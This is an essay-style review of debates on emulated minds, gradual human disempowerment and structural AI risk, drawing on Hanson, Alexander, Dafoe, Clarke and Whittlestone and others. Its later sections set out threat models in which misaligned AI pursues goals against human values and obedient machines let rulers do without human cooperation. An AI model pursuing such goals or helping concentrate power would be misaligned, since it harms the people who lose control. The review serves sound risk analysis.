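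The two never settled this. According to Overcoming Bias, Caplan checked five random pages of the book and declared 80 percent of it wrong. Hanson counted only 63 percent from Caplan's own notes, and traced half of that to the assumption of docility. But he had also conceded in his history of slavery that if slavery were legal and even one productive emulation were enslaved, her copies could fill every slave job. Its extent would then depend on the law and on which kinds of work slavery made more profitable, not on the supply of suitable victims.

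### Why competition would stop at human-like minds

Alexander recommended the book in a May 2016 review but thought Hanson's emulations were too human. He saw no reason why competition that can remove bodies, childhood and most leisure would not also remove workers' ability to fall in love.

Alexander's argument starts from the small adjustments that Hanson allows. Alexander, who prescribes psychiatric drugs, noted that some of them already suppress sexual desire and that stimulants help people concentrate. Their drawbacks are largely addiction and harm to the body. An emulation has no body, and a company could try an adjustment on thousands of copies and use a saved file to restore any that went mad. It might also let the boss switch a worker's feelings of reward on and off, so that she never wanted to think about anything except her task. Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between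 a world of such workers and an automated economy with nobody in it.

In a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson defended the usefulness of ordinary human minds. He argued that our habits survived because they helped our ancestors compete, so an employer would do better to adapt them than to discard them. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who are good at office politics, and love can hold a useful relationship together. He also pointed out that Alexander had a demanding full-time job and wrote long essays in the evenings, and doubted that drugs to make him forget about sex would make him much more productive.

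This argument is good for the first emulations, since engineers who don't understand a brain can't safely remove much of it, but it is less convincing for the last ones. A reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that a version of a worker who did the same job with 10 percent less computing power could take over a whole industry, because her copies could fill every position. Hanson expected emulations to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex and parenthood without losing major human abilities. But the two years he described would give researchers running at typical speed a thousand years or more to experiment, with as many test subjects as they could afford. He offered no assurances about the long run, and the changes he left open might happen within those two years.

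### The premise in 2026

Alexander also doubted that emulations would arrive before human-level AI designed without copying a brain. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in 20 years. They usually said 5 to 10 percent of the way. At a steady pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total. Hanson therefore assumed that designed AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, perhaps within a century.

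Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside large surveys of AI researchers in favour of informal chats, and had not asked neuroscientists the same question about emulation. He added that engineers have usually built something that works before understanding the biological version, as with cars, which have engines rather than artificial muscles. Peter McCluskey, who also reviewed the book that May, considered the idea that human-level intelligence is too complex to understand one of its least certain assumptions.

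Alexander was right about the order. Designed AI now does a great deal of programming and office work, and no laboratory has emulated a human brain or come near it. In 2016, the people simulating a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, were still reluctant to say that their model behaved much like the animal. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Another team used the diagram to build a simplified model that predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. A wiring diagram shows only which cells connect, but an emulation also needs a good model of how each kind of cell changes the signals it receives.

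The book has failed as a forecast of which technology would transform the economy first. Emulations may still come later, perhaps with the help of AI, although Saad judged in 2025 that detailed ones might be decades away. By then there may be little work for them. Hanson's era depends on strong demand for emulated workers, which he expected because he thought other machines would still be far behind.

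### From emulations to programs that somebody owns

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, had already separated the predictions that hold for any machine that can be copied and can do most human jobs from those that apply only to copies of people. The first group includes very fast growth, wages that fall to the cost of the machine, and humans who can support themselves only from what they own. These predictions carry over to AI programs with little change. The prediction of short-lived copies does too. Companies already start many copies of one AI model, give each a task and shut it down afterwards, and they don't need to find a model that accepts being shut down.

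Retirement might be less sudden with designed AI. In the MIT interview, Hanson said that emulations are such close substitutes for people that once they were better at some jobs, they would probably be better at nearly all. Machines less like people could leave people with an advantage in more jobs, at least for a time.

Another difference is that emulations earn wages and AI programs don't. Suppose an emulation earns $12 an hour and pays $10 of it for hardware. She can spend or save the other $2, and if enough emulations save, they will come to own a growing share of the world's wealth. An AI program's customer pays $10 for the hardware and perhaps something to the program's developer, and all of this goes to human owners or their companies. The prediction that humans' share of wealth will shrink therefore doesn't apply to AI programs, as long as they can't own anything. Humans would keep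 all the wealth, but a very small number of them might own most of it.

After the talk, an audience member asked Hanson what would change if humans owned all the emulations and some technology kept the emulations from revolting. Such emulations would be close to controllable machines. Hanson replied that most things would stay the same, again because wages would be so low. He is right about the price of labour, but he leaves out his argument that free emulations would respect human property because they would have savings to protect, expect to retire and know some humans. A program has no savings or retirement, so it would have no such reason to respect human property.

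An obedient program wouldn't steal on its own either, so the danger would come from people who control more machines or who run the government. Large owners would still want courts to protect them from one another. Those courts might also help small shareholders, but they wouldn't help people without property.

Hanson thought that giving every emulation a vote would work badly, and he suggested weighting votes by speed. Owned programs have no votes, so humans would remain the whole electorate. But emulations would be people whom a ruler had to persuade, and an emulated police force might refuse to fire on a crowd. An obedient program would do what its operator told it, so a government that used programs as police and officials would need much less cooperation from anybody. Hanson's emulations would have been some protection against this, which is a large part of what worried Kulveit and colleagues.

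Hanson's forecasts about marriage, religion and holidays also depend on emulations being people. So does part of his case that their world would be good, which is that it would contain a vast number of poor but worthwhile lives. If AI programs aren't conscious, an economy that runs on them has no such lives to weigh against what humans lose.

### Too little competition

Hanson kept his growth forecast after designed AI advanced faster than brain emulation. In a later post, quoted in the reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. But his main worry has changed, and he now thinks there is too little competition between cultures, whereas Alexander and Bostrom feared that too much competition would strip away what people value.

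*Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* sets out the argument from a talk Hanson gave in 2024. Selection between species matters more for adaptation than selection within one, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. In the last few centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and there is less war and famine to eliminate the ones that work badly. Cultures still change, but there is now little selection against harmful changes. If a thousand valleys have their own customs, a harmful custom ruins one valley and the neighbours learn from it, but if they all share one culture, it can spread to every valley and leave no healthy neighbour to imitate.

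In the Nothing Human interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson says in summary that "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it". According to the notes for an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, he warns that the present world order will probably collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive one unless it radically changes course. On Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had become a bit more optimistic about solving the problem if broadly human-level AI or emulations arrive before civilization falls.

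In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called the gradual disempowerment paper's argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but he was "very far from convinced" and asked when humans had ever been in control. He credited Hanson with realising this some years earlier and still worrying about it. Susan Calvin made much the same point to comfort Byerley in Asimov's story. Hanson worries because, with nobody steering culture, nobody can be relied on to correct it.

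Kulveit and colleagues also explain past success differently from Hanson. They argue that institutions served people because they needed people's work and cooperation, while he argues that cultures that served their members badly lost out to cultures that served them better. If Hanson is right, AI might help by bringing back competition between cultures. But cultures have had to keep their members alive and working to win, and a culture that ran on machines could win without doing either.

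## Structural risk in the first AI governance agendas, 2015–2019

Hanson's account of competing cultures resembles an argument that the political scientist Allan Dafoe made about technology in 2015. Dafoe saw some merit in technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it, though scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's theories. He thought both sides of the debate could be right at different scales. A single city can decide to keep cars out of its centre, but across many countries and several generations people have less choice, because economic and military competition limits which arrangements last. He called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

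In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), Dafoe used Japan, a case from his master's thesis, to argue that military and economic competition limits how far a group can build the society it wants. The Tokugawa rulers had kept the country largely closed to foreigners for more than two centuries when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships in 1853 to demand access to its ports. The regime fell within fifteen years.

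Japan survived the competition, though. It adopted foreign weapons, factories and conscription but kept its language and its emperor. The Tokugawa order could not last, but the Japanese still had considerable choice about what replaced it. Dafoe's mechanism can therefore work through imitation as well as defeat, and values that barely reduce competitiveness can survive it.

Dafoe told Wiblin that he had first meant to study how AI would affect labour, but had turned to war and great-power politics. He came back to AI in 2016, after the program AlphaGo showed that machines could beat the best Go players, and got in touch with Bostrom. By 2018 he was directing the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. His route into the field may help explain why the Center's first agenda focuses so much on rival states.

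### Four sources of catastrophe

In August 2018, Dafoe's *AI Governance* set out a research agenda for the new field and named four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. At least three of them could happen even if the machines obey, though Dafoe did not sort them on that basis.

| Source of catastrophe | How AI could bring it about | Possible with obedient machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust totalitarianism | Surveillance, lie detection, manipulation and autonomous weapons keep a ruler in power | Yes, and the ruler relies on their obedience |
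| Great-power war | AI gives a state a reason to strike first, or speeds up a crisis until nobody can manage it | Yes |
| Misaligned superhuman AI | Very capable systems pursue goals that differ from human values | Usually not |
| Systematic value erosion from competition | Rivals keep giving up what they value in order to keep up | Yes |

The fourth risk could arise "even if we escape the previous three acute risks", which include misaligned AI. In Dafoe's definition, each competitor "repeatedly confronts a steep trade-off" between what it ultimately wants and what it must do to keep its wealth and power. Bostrom had described the same process in 2004, and Alexander's multipolar traps work in much the same way.

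The word "steep" matters because the size of the loss determines how quickly a country falls behind. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and one of them insists that human officials review every important decision a machine makes. If the reviews slow its growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, its rival needs about 700 years to become twice as rich. If they slow it by five points, the rival needs about 14. Many practices that slow growth only slightly can therefore survive centuries of competition, while one that slows it a lot can disappear within a generation.

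Competitors can give up the safety of their machines, among other things. Dafoe roughly grouped opinions about how much preventing catastrophe adds to the cost of developing a system: 1 to 10 percent on the easy view, 10 to 100 percent on the middle view, and more than 100 percent on the hard view. A laboratory can probably afford the first even if its rivals spend nothing on safety, but on the hard view it has to spend more than twice as much as they do to build the same product. Dafoe therefore expected racing to make misaligned machines much more likely, so the third and fourth risks are not really separate.

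Dafoe was more hopeful than Bostrom about the remedy. He described all four risks as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and thought the right institutions could greatly reduce and plausibly eliminate them. This is in slight tension with the 2015 article, since an institution that weakens its members should not last either. The two views are compatible if the institution covers all the serious competitors, as an arms treaty might. Bostrom would have called a strong enough treaty of this kind a singleton.

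### Power moving from publics to elites

The agenda's section on forms of government is about what would make a state more or less democratic once it has advanced AI. Dafoe thought power might shift towards whoever has the money and authority to use the most powerful systems, such as companies, governments and other elites. Cheap surveillance would help the authorities find their opponents. Autonomous weapons would let a dictator use force without the consent of officers. As Dafoe pointed out in the interview, authoritarian governments have often fallen because the army refused to fire on the crowd.

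Dafoe also listed technologies that could help citizens. Software could collect promises from voters who prefer a small party, each agreeing to vote for it if 40 percent of the other voters did the same. Personal advisers could explain a bill to people who have no time to read it. But he thought an adviser this good might require AI close to human level, and so might reach citizens well after rulers had their cameras and weapons.

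In the agenda, Dafoe agreed with the economists that labour's share of income would keep shrinking and inequality would rise. He also feared that countries would compete to attract capital by cutting taxes and welfare, a problem Moravec had left unsolved in his plan for pensions. He asked whether states could negotiate and enforce a global tax system to stop this, or whether AI companies might be too tied to particular places to leave.

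The agenda then raises the question of what the public would demand in response. It cites a study of 17 European countries in which people whose jobs were easier to automate supported redistribution more. Another study, of 15 European democracies, found that people more exposed to automation leaned towards nationalist and radical-right parties. In the United States, more exposed districts were more likely to support Donald Trump in 2016. These findings are about people who have lost economic security but still have a vote that politicians want, so they don't show what happens to people whom a government can safely ignore.

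Dafoe considered these domestic questions less relevant if human-level AI arrived within ten years. That may be true of slow changes such as the rise of a new party, but the balance of power between rulers and citizens could matter most if the change were too quick for the public to organise.

### Harm with no malfunction and no malice

By early 2019, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do wrong. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (11 February 2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division covers only the last step before the harm. They proposed a third view, the structural perspective, which concerns how a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives, and how these in turn affect what people do with the technology.

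Zwetsloot and Dafoe opened with the example of railways in the First World War. On one common account, the railways made the war worse. European armies planned to reach the front by train, and their timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited to see whether its neighbour was bluffing risked falling behind. The trains ran as their engineers had intended, and many of the governments thought they were defending themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how technology that works as intended can make it harder for a government to act cautiously.

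AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. A state is less likely to launch a nuclear attack if it expects the victim to have enough missiles left to strike back. Many of those missiles are safe because they are hidden on submarines. If AI became good enough at analyzing sensor data to find the submarines, each side in a crisis might fear losing its missiles and feel pressure to use them first. AI would have contributed to the resulting war by finding submarines as its owners intended, even if no autonomous weapons were used.

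Even sensible leaders might then accept a great deal of danger. In *AI Governance*, a 2022 handbook chapter that shares its main title with the agenda, Dafoe made a rough estimate from a model called the war of attrition. Two rivals keep raising the stakes until one gives up, and both bear the losses from the risks they have taken. In a typical version, each side's loss averages a third of what winning is worth to it. By this reasoning, a leader might accept a one in three chance of nuclear war if they believed that winning the AI race would improve on the present by as much as a nuclear war would worsen it. Dafoe added that real rivals could do worse than the model, because each may think its own safety work is better than the other's and respond to recklessness that doesn't exist.

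In all these cases AI, or the railway, changes the structure. The structure can also influence AI, as in the article's example of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its poor vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors. A new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit, and the staff wanted to show progress.

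Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that a problem is structural if the danger stays about the same when only one person behaves differently. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope is so steep than who set off the snow. The Uber crash meets this test only in part. Another engineer might well have given in to the same pressure, but one firm order from the chief executive could have kept the car's automatic braking on. Nuclear rivalry meets it much better, because if one state gives up its advantage alone, its rival still has its missiles.

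A legislature can require every car company in its country to keep its cars' brakes enabled, so that none loses by doing so, but nobody has that authority over countries. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would probably build fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Zwetsloot and Dafoe took some comfort from the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, though the latter is a mixed precedent because the United States left it in 2002 after thirty years.

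The article is especially valuable to anyone interested in controllable machines because its account of risk includes them. The ten shipping companies, whose scheduling systems all follow instructions, have had no accident, and none of their owners has misused anything. A regulator who looked only for faults and misuse would find nothing to correct, however badly the resulting market treated the crews.

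### A perspective or a category

The term "structural risk" spread quickly, and people began to use it in different ways. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Clarke and Whittlestone tried to clarify it. They argued that structure is mainly a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They thought it better to ask how much a particular danger would shrink if the people involved had different incentives.

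They still found two groups useful, one for each of the article's two directions. The first contains AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The second contains non-AI risks that AI makes worse, such as a nuclear war that begins because AI makes submarines easier to find. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. If researchers release a language model to win recognition and a propagandist then uses it to flood the internet with lies, both incentives and malice contributed to the harm.

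One of Clarke and Whittlestone's examples comes close to gradual disempowerment. In some stories about slow progress in AI, competent people who mean no harm hand over more and more control to machines, because only those who do so stay competitive. Clarke and Whittlestone counted this as a structural risk that involves neither accident nor misuse. But they also called these stories alignment failures, so the machines in them do not reliably pursue their operators' goals. Their list does not include a case in which the machines stay obedient throughout.

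Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, went further and wanted people to stop dividing the risks into accidents and misuse. The post argues that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept a small chance of it for a large personal benefit. Calling the result an accident excuses them even though they could see the danger, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it.

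Most of the replies were about terminology, but some were substantive. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that "structural" deflects blame more than "accident" does, the reverse of Krueger's view. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger granted the point but worried that talk of accidents implies that developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

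Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended a simpler division between machines that do what their designers intended and machines that do not. He noted that the first kind could cause disaster without any bad actors, since two sides in a war could both have obedient machines and wipe out everyone else in the crossfire. His division is probably more useful for the older texts because it separates Alexander's battery company from Williamson's humanoids, while "structural" could cover parts of both.

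Clarke had meanwhile lost some enthusiasm for the categories. In the comments on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a reader objected that the Uber engineers must have known what they were doing, so the crash was hardly an accident. Clarke replied that when things go wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a mixture of all three. Labelling a disaster by its main cause requires deciding what "mostly" means, and Clarke no longer thought this worth the trouble. Another commenter suggested borrowing from the law, which distinguishes recklessness and negligence from both intention and pure accident. By that standard the engineers were probably reckless, a label that would help a court punish them but do little to prevent another team under the same pressure from acting the same way.

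*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) kept the category and enlarged it, adding to Clarke's two groups a third for feedback loops, in which each effect strengthens its cause. Kilian's historical example is unrestricted submarine warfare, which all sides had thought unthinkable before Germany began it in the First World War and the others followed. The May 2025 revision includes a possible loop much like Kaczynski's account of growing dependence on machines. Kilian adds that this process might speed itself up because the system's earlier choices become the material for its later ones, and the range of options narrows.

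Kilian's scheme is so broad that it counts both the use of AI to design a biological weapon and the effects of social media on teenagers as structural. Almost all harms have some earlier cause in society or technology, so a category based on earlier causes includes nearly all of them. Clarke and Whittlestone's question about incentives avoids this problem because the answer can be "not much".

Their advice has had limited effect. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks together as things for organisations to manage. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses structural reasoning without relying on the category. It argues that an AI company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, without negligence or malice, because the drift happens through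 the procedures themselves. The paper also claims that warnings about AI have been almost exclusively about the systems' power. This overlooks the Uber example, which illustrated a similar point about organisations seven years earlier.

### Workers, soldiers and supporters

Very little of the work from 2018 and 2019 concerns people who are no longer economically useful. Dafoe listed mass unemployment first when he told Wiblin what AI might do without further breakthroughs, but his article with Zwetsloot mentions the displacement of labour in only one clause, between monopolies and privacy. The agenda has a short section on jobs, which treats their loss as a cause of inequality and political anger. It has only two sentences on how inequality affects forms of government, and they recommend reviewing the existing literature.

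The agenda comes closest to the later argument when it discusses soldiers, whose consent a dictator would no longer need. The same reasoning applies to a government that needs people's taxes or a factory owner who fears a strike, but Dafoe did not extend it to them in his sections on government and jobs. In his account, citizens lose power because the state gets better at watching, persuading and repressing them, which could happen even if they all still had jobs.

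By 2022 he had extended it. The handbook chapter keeps the four risks but adds inequality to the first, alongside authoritarianism, on the grounds that a weaker position for labour could undermine the relative equality on which democracy rests. It also gives more examples of the fourth, including the erosion of privacy and equality. Another example is Mark Zuckerberg's plan, in his notes for an appearance before Congress, to answer calls to break up Facebook by warning that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

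Dafoe then answered the objection that centuries of competition and new technology have, on the whole, left people better off. He argued that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. It did improve after the industrial revolution, but perhaps because machines made workers more productive and nations came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens for their strength. AI could reverse the trend if it greatly reduced the value of human labour and also made governments less dependent on their citizens' support.

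This is the central political claim of *Position*, made three years earlier in a few sentences. Dafoe stated two conditions, and one could hold without the other. For example, a government that no longer needs workers may still need soldiers or votes. He did not explain how losing one kind of usefulness might lead to losing the next, and wrote that the mechanisms needed much more work. He thought the process, being slow, might be easier to notice and manage than a sudden catastrophe, but feared that it might never attract enough attention for anyone to act in time.
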